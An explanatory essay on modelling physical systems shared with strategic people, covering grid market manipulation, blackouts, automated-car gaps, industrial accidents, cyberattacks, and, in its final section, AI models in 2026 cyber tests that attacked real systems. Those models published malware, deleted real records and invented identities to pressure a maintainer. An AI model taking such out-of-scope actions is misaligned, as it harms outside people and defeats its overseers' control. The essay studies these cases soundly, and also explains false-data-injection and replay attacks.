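Gradual change gives engineers time to respond. Abrupt changes in a plant, such as a new grade of paper or a cleaned heat exchanger, mostly come from its own staff's decisions, which they can announce. Some human habits also change slowly, and a model of how many people commute on a Tuesday might last for months. But a news story can change what people believe within hours, and nobody has to tell the AI's developers in advance. The AI may also speed up such changes. Chemists can measure how much faster a catalyst ages in a hotter reactor, but developers may have no comparable way to measure a new AI's effect on people's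 habits.

Ease of measurement is also a matter of degree. A plant's laboratory can analyse a sample and compare the result with the model's prediction on the same day. An AI that writes software can check its work even faster by running the program. The developer of an AI that gives medical or financial advice can easily record whether users came back, but may never learn whether the advice harmed them. Updating the model on the recorded data would improve its predictions of return visits but might not correct its errors about harm.

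Experiments are the most promising of the three, because an online service can run larger ones than any refinery. Suppose a company randomly splits a million users evenly between two versions of a message, and about half of each group follows the advice. If users decide independently, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 0.1 percentage points. A step test on a noisy plant is unlikely to be that precise.

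A step test has other advantages, though. When the engineer moves the valve back, the temperature returns to roughly where it was, so the same plant can serve as its own comparison 50 times. A person can't unhear an argument, and may repeat it to someone in the other group. The engineer also knows every input that the controller can use. A valve tested at several positions between shut and fully open is unlikely to behave completely differently in between, whereas an AI can write a message unlike any that the company has tested.

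## Electricity grids and roads: known physics shared with strategic people

An electricity grid resembles a large plant that many companies run together. Engineers can calculate how its lines will respond to any pattern of generation and demand, but each company tries to make money through what it chooses to generate or buy. On roads, similarly, a car's braking distance follows from mechanics, but the driver ahead may brake for reasons nobody else can see.

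### How power flows through a grid

The state of a grid is the voltage at every node, meaning every point where lines, generators or customers connect. On an alternating-current grid each voltage has a size, V, and a phase angle, θ, which describes how far its oscillation runs ahead of the others or behind them. The net power that generators and customers put into the network at node i is

P_i = Σ_j V_i V_j [G_ij cos(θ_i − θ_j) + B_ij sin(θ_i − θ_j)],

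where G and B are fixed electrical properties of the lines. The equation is a conservation law, because whatever enters a node has to leave it. A similar equation covers reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment on it without delivering any net energy. A surplus of reactive power raises the voltage.

On high-voltage lines, the power flow is approximately proportional to the difference in voltage angle between the two ends. Suppose three identical lines join nodes A, B and C in a triangle, and a generator at A supplies 90 MW to a town at C. The route through B is twice as long as the direct line, so it carries half as much power, 30 MW against 60, regardless of any contract. If the direct line can carry only 50 MW, the grid operator has to move some of the generation to B. With A generating 60 MW and B generating 30 MW, the direct line carries exactly 50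 MW.

The operator's software estimates the grid's present state by finding the voltages that best fit all the meter readings. This is data reconciliation with the power-flow equations in place of a plant's mass balances. In the triangle, for instance, when only A generates, the flow on the direct line must equal the sum of the flows from A to B and from B to C.

### How traders exploited California's market rules

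California opened a wholesale electricity market in 1998. A power exchange auctioned electricity for the next day, and an independent system operator, which ran most of the grid, bought any more that was needed in real time. The market worked well for about two years. Then a drought reduced the region's hydropower, and prices rose sharply from May 2000. Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002), in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, put wholesale spending at $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000, up from $2.04 billion a year earlier.

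Staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates such markets in the United States, investigated. Their final report, *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), describes several schemes that the energy company Enron and others used. One, "death star", exploited the payments that the system operator made to anyone who relieved an overloaded line. In the triangle, scheduling 30 MW from C to A would take 20 MW off the direct line. A trader using death star scheduled such a flow, and also scheduled the same energy back to its starting point over lines that the operator did not control. Nobody generated or used any extra power, so every P_i and the load on the line stayed the same, but the trader still received the payment.

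In May 1999, Enron scheduled 2,900 MW across a line with 15 MW of available capacity, which FERC staff describe as the first instance of these congestion strategies. In another scheme, "wheel-out", a trader scheduled power over a line it knew was out of service, and the operator would cancel the schedule and pay for the congestion relief. FERC staff concluded that such schemes raise prices "but do not factor into actual power flows". The power-flow equations therefore remained accurate, but the market's designers had wrongly assumed that companies would submit honest schedules.

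Not every scheme worked as planned. Enron paid $3.6 million for 62% of the rights to collect payments when an important route within the state was congested from north to south. To make the route look congested, it then overstated its customers' demand in the south and understated it in the north. It collected about $33 million in July and August 2000. But FERC's staff found that Enron had generally failed to move the congestion price, because two large utilities usually set it. Most of the profit came from other companies' behavior.

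Buyers exploited the rules as well. The real-time price had a cap, so when the day-ahead price was high, the utility PG&E bought less in the day-ahead auction and left the rest for the real-time market. For one hour on 26 August 2000, it expected to need 9,060 MW. It would have bought all of this in the auction at $75 or less, but the price was $249, and it bought only 3,813 MW. The other 58% had to come from the real-time market, which was designed to supply less than 5% of demand.

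Enron and others responded by overstating their customers' demand so that they could sell the surplus at the real-time price. On 20 and 21 May 2000, that price reached $750, while the day-ahead price was $40 to $50. On 22 May, Enron and a Canadian company, separately or together, overscheduled between 1,000 and 2,000 MW and made money. They did it again the next day, but the real-time price fell to about $200 and the day-ahead price rose to between $300 and $500, so the scheme stopped making money for a while. This resembles the bridge whose drivers all react to the last forecast. Professional traders also found the market hard to predict. Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues conclude in *Trading Inefficiencies in California's Electricity Markets* that fast-changing rules and one buyer's attempt to push prices down made it difficult for traders to profit from the gap between the two prices.

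Traders also gave false reports of natural gas sales to the trade publications that calculate price indices, and gas prices helped to set electricity prices. FERC's staff could not confirm that the publications could recognise invented trades. A false flow reading on a grid does not balance with the readings from other meters, but an invented trade need not contradict any other report.

The schemes only partly explain the crisis. FERC staff identified the root causes as a supply shortage and a badly designed market, and thought that manipulation would have failed without them. They also found no evidence that the schemes in Enron's memos had contributed to the blackouts during the crisis. The system operator blamed the winter blackouts on too little available generation and limited transmission from south to north. But companies partly control how much generation is available. FERC staff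 left the withholding of power stations to a separate inquiry, and Reliant paid $13.8 million to settle a case about withholding on two days. Strategic behaviour can thus affect the physical grid through companies' decisions about which power stations to run, even when the grid's equations all hold.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, in a failure that began with the voltage. A 49-member expert panel investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, whose *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls it the first blackout of its kind. In 20 seconds, three groups of mainly solar and wind generators producing a total of about 2,000 MW disconnected in Spain. That was only 8% of the 25,638 MW that, according to Digital Substation, Spain lost in the end.

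The remaining 92% followed because of a feedback loop. Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, to prevent damage. Many had been absorbing reactive power, so their disconnection left a larger surplus and pushed the voltage up further. Within four seconds of the third group disconnecting, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too. Automatic defences in Spain and Portugal cut off some customers, which helps when there is too little generation but could not stop the voltage from rising.

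Several conditions had left the grid exposed:

- Spain allowed its main lines to run at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, which left little margin before generators would disconnect.
- Many solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant that absorbs 20 units at 100 MW absorbs only 10 at 50 MW, so cutting its output raises the voltage.
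- Operators had to switch on reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, by hand. About 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use at 12:32, and there wasn't time to connect the rest.
- Shortly before, operators had successfully damped oscillations across the grid, but the measures they used also lightened the load on the lines and raised the voltage.

The cascade was consistent with the laws of electricity, but to predict it a modeller would have needed the protection settings of a great many generators, and many of these settings departed from the official requirements or did not suit the system. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that even afterwards the panel had serious difficulty obtaining good data from several Spanish distributors and generating companies.

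The Iberian blackout is a fairly good example of a physical system failing without anyone trying to exploit it, though people's incentives still played a part. Damian Cortinas, the chair of ENTSO-E's board, said that nothing in the findings pointed to a cyber-attack, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, says report*. Spanish rules required conventional power stations to keep their reactive power close to a set value at least 75% of the time, but stations faced no economic consequence for failing to do so, and some did not comply. The panel did not assign liability, and the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, which had a representative on it, denied any wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*.

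### A safe following distance

An engineer can predict a car's own motion from its speed, brakes and tyres. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 25 m. Nobody can calculate in the same way whether the driver ahead is about to brake. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed a set of rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, that avoids having to predict this. For a car following another in the same lane, the safe distance is

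d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time and a is its greatest possible acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_r or harder, and the front car never brakes harder than b_f.

The formula describes the worst case that these limits allow. The front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating, and the rear car then brakes only as hard as it has promised to. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers. Suppose both travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s, a is 2 m/s², b_r is 5 and b_f is 8. Then

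d = 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 m.

Like the cautious model of the water tank's operator, the formula needs limits on behavior but no forecast of it. The result is also useful, because 29 m is a practical distance to keep on a road, whereas the cautious model of a person reading a message ruled nothing out.

The guarantee holds only if the assumed limits are correct. If the front car has better brakes than expected and slows at 10 m/s², its stopping distance is 5 m shorter, and the rear car hits it at about 7 m/s (25 km/h). The limits also vary with the weather. If rain reduces b_r to 3 and b_f to 5, the safe distance becomes 44 m. Zou argues more generally that an automated vehicle has to keep checking whether the assumptions behind its safety case still hold, and work out what follows if they don't.

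Other drivers can also take away the safe distance by cutting in. Under the rules, a driver who does this is responsible for the danger, and the automated car must brake until the distance is safe again. No collisions happen if everyone follows the rules and the limits are right. The automated car can avoid causing a crash even when another driver breaks the rules, but it may still be involved in one.

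### How people drive around automated vehicles

People may break the assumptions more often when they recognise an automated car. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines this using recordings that the robotaxi company Waymo made with its cars. The median gap was 7.58 m in the 706 cases where a driver cut in ahead of the Waymo car, and 9.57 m in the 3,172 cases where a driver cut in ahead of another human driver nearby.

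With the values in the worked example, a car travelling at 45 km/h behind one at 52 km/h needs a gap of about 12 m. These are roughly the median speeds in the Waymo cases, so by this measure a typical cut-in leaves the automated car too close to the car in front.

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Some drivers may deliberately exploit a car they expect to give way, while others may have learned that it brakes smoothly and reliably, and so feel safe with a smaller gap. In a field experiment they cite, people accepted smaller gaps around an automated car, which the researchers attributed to exploitation.

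The researchers' data are fairly good evidence that drivers leave different gaps, but weaker evidence that they take advantage of the Waymo car. In 91% of the Waymo cases, the driver who cut in was going at least as fast as the Waymo car, so the gap was not closing at that moment, and a shorter gap is less dangerous when the car ahead is pulling away. The researchers still found a difference of 1.7 m when they compared cases where the car behind was going at similar speeds, but they did not also match the difference in speed between the two cars. Gaps below 5 m were rarer in front of the Waymo car, at 9% compared with 14%.

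The direction of the effect may also depend on the vehicle. In the driving-simulator study *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), the proportion of time people spent following at short gaps fell from 28.5% to 18.1% as the share of automated trucks rose. The result still needs confirmation on real roads, where studies of light trucks have found the opposite difference in gaps. The preferred gap also varied more between episodes within a single drive than between drivers, so an engineer who measured one fixed preference per driver would miss most of the variation.

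### Simulated road users

Developers test automated cars in simulated traffic, where they can repeat dangerous situations without hurting anyone. Replaying recorded traffic is not enough, because recorded cars can't react. If the automated car brakes earlier than the car in the recording did, the vehicle behind will drive into it. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds on models that learn to drive from recordings and respond to each other. But small errors in these models accumulate until the simulated cars are in situations that no real driver produced.

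The main benchmark for such models is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. *ECoSim* (2026) describes the task as simulating up to 128 road users for 8 seconds, 32 times. The score compares nine features of the simulations, including speed, distance to the nearest object and distance to the edge of the road, with what really happened. For each feature, software divides the possible values into bins and counts how many of the 32 futures fall into the same bin as the real vehicle. If 16 do so at one moment and 4 at another, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.125, and their geometric mean is 0.25. The total score is a weighted sum over the features. Even a perfect simulator would score less than 1, because it would divide its futures between bins whenever a real driver might have acted differently.

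*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists a score of 0.7855 for the model SMART-R1 and 0.7145 for its own model, which lets the user adjust how the simulated drivers behave. A safety tester may still prefer the adjustable model, because the drivers who matter most for safety are often rare in recordings.

A high realism score does not show that simulated drivers are safe. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a model trained on 52 days of human driving with agents that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves. The model trained on human driving scored higher for realism, 0.755 against 0.725, but had a higher collision rate. The score also covers only some of the vehicles, so *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds checks for abnormal behaviour by everything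 that moves. Ahmadi and colleagues trained their model directly on the score. They report that this made the traffic more realistic, but a score is weaker evidence of realism in general once a model has been trained to raise it.

The benchmark has a more basic limit for verifying a new automated car. It scores a model on how well it reproduces what people did around the cars that made the recordings, and contains no record of what they would do around a car that behaves differently. Alhuraish and colleagues point out that common traffic simulators take their gap sizes from studies of human drivers alone, and so underestimate how often people cut in front of automated cars. This is the Lucas critique applied to traffic. Eight seconds is also too short for people to learn how a new car behaves, which may take weeks.

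### Four dimensions of a digital twin

*Missing Dimensions* (Bordeleau, 2026) divides what a digital twin may need to cover into four dimensions: engineered, natural or biological, human, and social. In its running example, the digital twin of a smart building might begin with heating and ventilation, then add weather and daylight, then each occupant's preferences and disabilities, and finally the way groups share rooms. The table applies the same division to grids and roads.

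| Dimension | Bordeleau's building | An electricity grid | A road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | Heating, lifts and lighting | Lines, generators and reactors | Cars, brakes and signals |
| Natural or biological | Weather, daylight and air quality | Sunshine, wind and river flow | Rain, ice and fog |
| Human | One occupant's comfort and needs | An operator deciding whether to switch on a reactor | A driver choosing a gap |
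| Social | Groups sharing rooms | Companies bidding in a market | Shared customs about who gives way |

A building's digital twin can draw on energy meters for equipment and weather stations for the surroundings, but its data on occupants come from sources such as wearable devices, badge readers and stated preferences, and its data on groups from room bookings and surveys. Bordeleau expects uncertainty to increase at each step from equipment to groups, and the model to go out of date faster. The proposed response is to use less automatic control and more advice as the twin extends to people. The twin may adjust ventilation after a fault, but it should offer occupants options instead of deciding what is comfortable.

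This position paper does not measure the uncertainty of any dimension, and examples from electricity grids suggest that its ordering of dimensions by uncertainty is not always right. Total electricity demand on a winter evening is a social quantity, yet it is usually much easier to forecast than the time one household will switch on its oven. The Iberian cascade took place largely among machines, and it surprised the people in charge of them. Advice can also be reflexive, because if a digital twin recommends the same quiet room to everyone, people will fill the room.

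### What makes people more predictable

Contracts can change whether a power company gains by withholding electricity. Suppose a generator can produce 1,000 MW at a cost of $50 per MWh, and the market price is $100. By withholding 100 MW, it can push the price up to $120. If it sells everything at the market price, withholding raises its profit from $50,000 to $63,000 an hour. If it has already sold 800 MW at a fixed $100, withholding reduces its profit from $50,000 to $47,000. A modeller who knows about the contract can predict that the company won't withhold, without knowing anything about its managers' character. FERC's staff expected long-term contracts to have this kind of effect in California, where the original rules had forced the big utilities to buy almost all their power at short notice.

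Rules work less reliably, because people look for ways around them. California's price cap gave PG&E its reason to delay buying power. It also encouraged traders to send power out of the state and sell it back at the last minute, since the system operator would pay more than the cap to avoid a blackout. A broader order in June 2001 required generators to run and limited prices across the West. It calmed the market, and prices in California never reached the new limits, according to FERC's *Addressing the 2000–2001 Western Energy Crisis* (2005). Rules also need enforcement. By April 2005, companies had agreed to pay $4.3 billion in settlements over the crisis, whereas a Spanish power station lost nothing by ignoring the rule on reactive power.

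People are predictable in large groups as long as they don't all react to the same thing. During the Iberian blackout, small generators such as rooftop solar systems disconnected as the voltage rose, and the grid operator's main lines had to supply the missing power. Automated cars could behave in a similarly correlated way, because one software update can change how thousands of them drive overnight.

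### How far these cases isolate strategic behaviour

California comes closest to a natural experiment, because the laws of power flow and most of the equipment were the same in the summers of 1999 and 2000. But drought conditions, gas prices and market rules changed. Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak try to separate these influences by estimating what prices would have been if no company had used its market power. They divide the payments into production costs, the profits that cheaper generators would have earned in a competitive market, and the remainder, which they attribute to market power. The result depends on their estimate of production costs, which include a large share for gas, and FERC's staff found that traders had been distorting the price of gas.

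Physical conditions also determine how much strategic behaviour can achieve, so the two effects don't simply add up. An earlier paper by the same economists, *Diagnosing Market Power in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (2000), found that market power had raised the cost of electricity by about 16% overall, but found little sign of it through most of the winter and spring of 1999. A generator can't raise the price while buyers have plenty of alternatives, but it may be able to set the price when water for hydropower is short and a transmission line is full. A model of the traders that fitted early 1999 would have failed in the summer of 2000, even if their motives had stayed the same.

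Roads would allow a cleaner test. Waymo's cars differ from ordinary cars in how they look, how they drive and where they go, so comparing the two can't separate the effects of these differences. An operator could run two groups of automated cars with identical software on the same streets, one with visible sensors and markings and the other disguised as ordinary cars. If drivers cut in equally closely in front of both groups, they are probably responding to how the cars move. If they cut in more closely only in front of the marked cars, they are acting on their beliefs about automated cars, which can change even if the cars don't.

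## Incidents in which a supposedly closed system was open

The simulated Tennessee Eastman plant can have only the faults that a programmer has written into it, but nobody can list every fault that a real plant could have. In several accidents and attacks, engineers relied on an incomplete list of reactions, a gauge with too small a range, or a network boundary that attackers crossed.

### A reaction missing from the model

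On 19 December 2007, a 2,450-gallon (about 9,300-litre) reactor at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, burst during its 175th batch of a petrol additive. The explosion killed four employees and injured 32 people. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) concludes that T2 had not recognised that the process could run away, meaning that heat from the reaction could speed it up until nobody could stop it.

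The first step of the recipe combined molten sodium with an organic compound in a solvent. In the CSB's tests, the intended reaction accelerated sharply at about 177 °C. Above 199 °C, the sodium also reacted with the solvent, in a second, more energetic reaction. One of T2's owners, a chemist, had run about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor. He never went above 193 °C, so he did not discover the second reaction, which later destroyed the plant.

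The temperature ceiling for the simple stirred tank assumed that only one known reaction occurred. Energy was also conserved in T2's reactor, but an energy balance that treats the solvent as inert omits a large source of heat.

The glass reactor was also misleading about cooling. It occasionally needed heating but never cooling, because a small vessel loses heat easily. A vessel of the same shape with 9,300 times the volume would have only about 440 times the surface area, so each litre would have about a twentieth as much surface through which to lose heat.

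Three of T2's first ten full-size batches heated up unexpectedly. The company kept changing the recipe instead of repeating a batch to isolate the problem, and after Batch 11 it told its investors that production was a success. At Batch 42 it increased the batch size by a third, and the CSB found no record of any new analysis. The earlier batches were a poor guide to the larger ones, which could release more energy and probably needed more cooling.

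The CSB concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible trigger. A single stuck valve or blocked pipe could have stopped the cooling water, and the operator had no backup supply ready.

Engineers prepare for such failures with independent protection layers, which are devices or procedures that limit harm if the main controls fail. T2's reactor had a disk designed to burst and release gas when pressure reached 400 psi (28 bar) above atmospheric. But employees told the CSB that the owner who sized the disk had considered only the hydrogen produced in normal operation. Although the disk was separate equipment, it depended on the same incomplete model as the rest of the plant.

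In the CSB's sealed test cells, the second reaction raised the pressure by about 32,000 psi per minute, fast enough to go from 400 psi to the reactor's rated limit of 600 psi in less than half a second. The CSB concluded that no vent set at 400 psi, whatever its size, was likely to save the reactor once the second reaction had begun. A disk set at 75 psi, a little above the normal pressure of 50 psi, would probably have prevented the explosion. The liquid would have boiled off during the first reaction, carrying away heat and reactants before the second could start.

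The lower setting would have worked even if nobody at T2 had known about the second reaction. A relief device can therefore make up for a gap in the model, but only if its designer has considered some kind of runaway and allowed for how fast it might develop.

### A gauge that read 2.64 metres

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it. The resulting explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180. Shortly before noon, the liquid in the tower was 30 m deep, fifteen times the normal level, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers, but the level transmitter showed 2.64 m and falling.

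A reading of 2.64 m was believable because it was close to the normal level of 2 m. But Video Highlight's *CSB Safety Video*, a summary of the agency's film about the accident, notes that the instrument was not designed to measure accurately above 10 feet (3 m). It sensed the buoyancy of a weight hanging in the liquid. Once the liquid covered the weight, the reading depended on the liquid's density instead of its depth. The density fell as the tower warmed, so the reading fell while the level rose.

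This was a failure of observability. A reading of 2.64 m was compatible with both a nearly normal tower and a dangerously full one, so nobody could have determined the true level from that instrument alone. Comparing the gauge with a mass balance, the simplest form of data reconciliation, could have exposed the error. The true level rose from 20 m to 30 m during the morning, so more liquid was entering the tower than leaving it, and the level could not have been falling.

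The alarms did not make up for the faulty gauge. One high-level alarm sounded at 3:05 a.m. According to EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* (2005), the indicator then showed the level returning towards normal from 7:30 a.m. until the explosion at 1:20 p.m., and several other alarms never sounded. CSB said in its preliminary findings that operators should not have started the tower, because the level indicator, the level alarm and a control valve were already malfunctioning. Previous startups had also produced high levels and pressures. The supervisor had left for a family emergency without naming a replacement, so one operator was overseeing the restart and several other units alone.

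The final protection was mechanical. Three emergency relief valves opened, according to a CSB digest of the case. Relief valves stop a vessel from bursting by letting its contents out, so those contents need somewhere safe to go. At Texas City the hot hydrocarbons went to a drum that released them into the open, where they exploded. All the deaths occurred in and around trailers, some as close as 121 feet (37 m) to the release. A safety case for the valves would therefore have had to cover the tower, the drum, the spread of the vapour and the places where people were working.

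### Stuxnet

Unlike the accidents at T2 and Texas City, the Stuxnet attack was deliberate. Stuxnet, discovered by security researchers in 2010, was a malicious program built to damage centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control network was not connected to the internet, so the program probably arrived on a removable drive or an engineer's laptop. It changed how the centrifuges ran while feeding the control system recordings of earlier, normal readings. Ralph Langner, a control-systems specialist who analysed the code, found that one version also took over the system that protected the centrifuges from excessive pressure.

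A recording of normal operation passes every test based on conservation laws, because the plant produced those readings earlier. To detect the replay, an engineer would need information that does not pass through the compromised computers, such as the reading on a gauge attached to the machine or the sound of a centrifuge running at the wrong speed.

Some protection also works without software. A spring-loaded relief valve opens at its set pressure whatever the control system does, and a separately wired trip can shut down a machine that spins too fast. Neither fully closes the system, since an intruder may be able to cause damage without reaching the set pressure or speed. Physical separation is also incomplete, because staff need to bring software updates and laptops into the plant.

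### False readings that agree with a grid's equations

A year before the discovery of Stuxnet, Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter published a theorem about false readings in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009). It applies to the linear approximation of a grid,

y = Hx + e,

where y is the list of meter readings, x is the grid's state and e is the list of meter errors. The operator's software finds the state x̂ that fits the readings best. It then checks the residual, y − Hx̂, which is the part of the readings that the best-fitting state can't explain. A large residual suggests a faulty meter.

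Suppose the readings are false but match a different state, x + c, so that they equal H(x + c) + e. The estimated state shifts by c, but the residual is the same as with the real readings. The false readings therefore pass the check whenever the real ones would have.

For example, when a triangle of lines carries 90 MW to a town, accurate meters read 60, 30 and 30 MW. Readings of 40, 20 and 20 MW fit the equations equally well, because accurate meters would show them if the town drew 60 MW. The check can establish that the readings fit the equations, but not that they describe the grid's actual state.

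The theorem thus limits observability when someone can choose the errors in the readings. A better statistical test of the same readings would not help, but outside information might. For instance, an operator might be suspicious if demand seemed to fall by a third on a cold evening.

The rank test for observability can check whether the meters that nobody can tamper with alone determine the state. If they do, every false state conflicts with at least one of them. In the triangle, two secure meters on different lines are enough, because the state consists of only two independent differences in voltage angle. But the equations cannot show whether a meter is secure, which depends on locks, wiring and the people with access to it.

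Liu, Ning and Reiter tested their result only on simulated grids. The attack would also be hard to carry out, because the intruder must know a good deal about the grid and be able to alter enough readings. Random meter faults would almost never produce the same pattern of errors.

### Attacks on energy and water systems in 2025 and 2026

On 29 December 2025, during snow and cold weather, intruders attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national team for responding to computer attacks, calls the attacks purely destructive. At the heating plant, security software blocked the intruders' malicious program. At the wind and solar farms, the intruders disabled equipment that grid companies used to supervise the sites remotely, and in two cases they also disabled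 protection relays, which detect electrical faults and isolate them.

The farms lost contact with the grid companies but kept generating, because generation did not depend on the damaged supervisory equipment. CERT Polska believes the intruders had enough access to interrupt generation. But even the loss of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the national grid. The grid companies typically require the farms to communicate with them through simple serial links, which made it less likely that the intruders could reach the companies' own networks.

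A second heating plant, which serves 50,000 residents, was attacked the same month. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reports that the attack shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water. The operators responded quickly, the outage was short, and customers did not lose heat.

The investigators took more than three months to establish that the intruders had got in through a private mobile network, which an organisation uses to connect its own equipment without the public internet. A configuration error allowed any device on this network to contact any other. CERT Polska found that the same configuration was common in Poland, and believes it is widespread elsewhere. Many organisations may therefore have a private network that is open to an intruder who gains control of one device.

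Intruders have also falsified operators' displays in the United States. In April 2026, CISA (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, warned that a group linked to Iran had done this while attacking internet-connected industrial controllers, including those in water, energy and local government systems. Seven federal bodies jointly produced the underlying advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, 2026), and updated it in July.

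Disconnecting such controllers from the internet removes the most direct route for an intruder, but the second Polish heating plant shows that intruders can also get in through a private network. Staff who can take over add protection, provided the equipment still responds to them and the intruder has not falsified the readings.

### AI tests that reached the real internet

In 2026, AI developers and government testers discovered that some of their test environments were less closed than they had thought. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an AI must break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in July, and the company added a fourth in September. In all four, the instructions said that the AI had no internet access, but a configuration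 error had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the company had also switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

Anthropic describes the incidents as follows:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
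- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts after concluding that it was on a replica of the whole internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, though it usually continued when researchers reran it from earlier points.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task.

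Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because the exercise network could reach it. The instructions didn't specify which systems were fair targets, because the designers had no need to do so if every reachable system was fictional. The only boundary was therefore the limit on what the network could reach, and a single wrong setting removed it.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but later concluded that the models' behaviour was also at fault. It identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness in pursuing the task. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers replayed its run with stronger signs that the internet was real, it acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much the same, and stopped only when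 the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic tested whether an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have flagged the incidents. It would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's reasoning and wrongly treated the environment as simulated. As with the level gauge at Texas City, the error and the evidence for checking it came from the same source. In tests, though, monitors that block actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably.

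The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had a different kind of incident in July 2026, after deliberately giving models internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had not expected a model to use the connection against real people. Models took 19 actions outside the scope of the test in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

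The runs were also less separate than the testers had intended. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed this incident for AISI in a simulator with no internet connection. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, although it usually said the attack would harm a real person when they asked it separately. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

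Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that a model's statement that it is in a simulation is weak evidence that it is. They cite OpenAI's finding that such statements also appear in 0.76% of its internal work with a model, where the tasks are real. The models that Anthropic released after Mythos 5 attacked less often in the simulator, but they also recognised more often that someone was testing their behaviour, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real systems.

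AISI (2026) says test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the networks had been isolated as intended. Isolation replaces an assumption about an AI's behaviour with one about cables and settings, which an engineer can inspect. Isolation can still fail. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's cases with one at OpenAI, in which models escaped an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Isolation is also less suited to everyday work than to tests, because an AI that handles someone's email or orders has to be connected to other people.

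### Why incident reports don't give failure rates

The CSB counted 167 serious accidents involving reactive chemicals in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001, which killed 108 people. It did not report how many reactors ran during those years, so the count is not enough to calculate the probability of an accident per reactor or per batch.

T2 had one explosion in 175 batches, but that rate would overestimate the danger at a typical plant, since people study T2 only because it exploded. Before the explosion, its record could have been falsely reassuring. If every batch had carried the same independent risk, 174 batches without an explosion would still have been consistent, at 95% confidence, with a risk of up to 1.7% per batch.

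The measured rate of AI incidents depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs, found among roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests where it thought a model could have reached the internet, or about 1 in 23,500. At AISI, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, or about 1 in 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two figures cover different models, tasks and degrees of internet access, and AISI's runs were partly connected. Neither is an estimate of how often AI systems misbehave in ordinary use, and AISI says it cannot yet give one.

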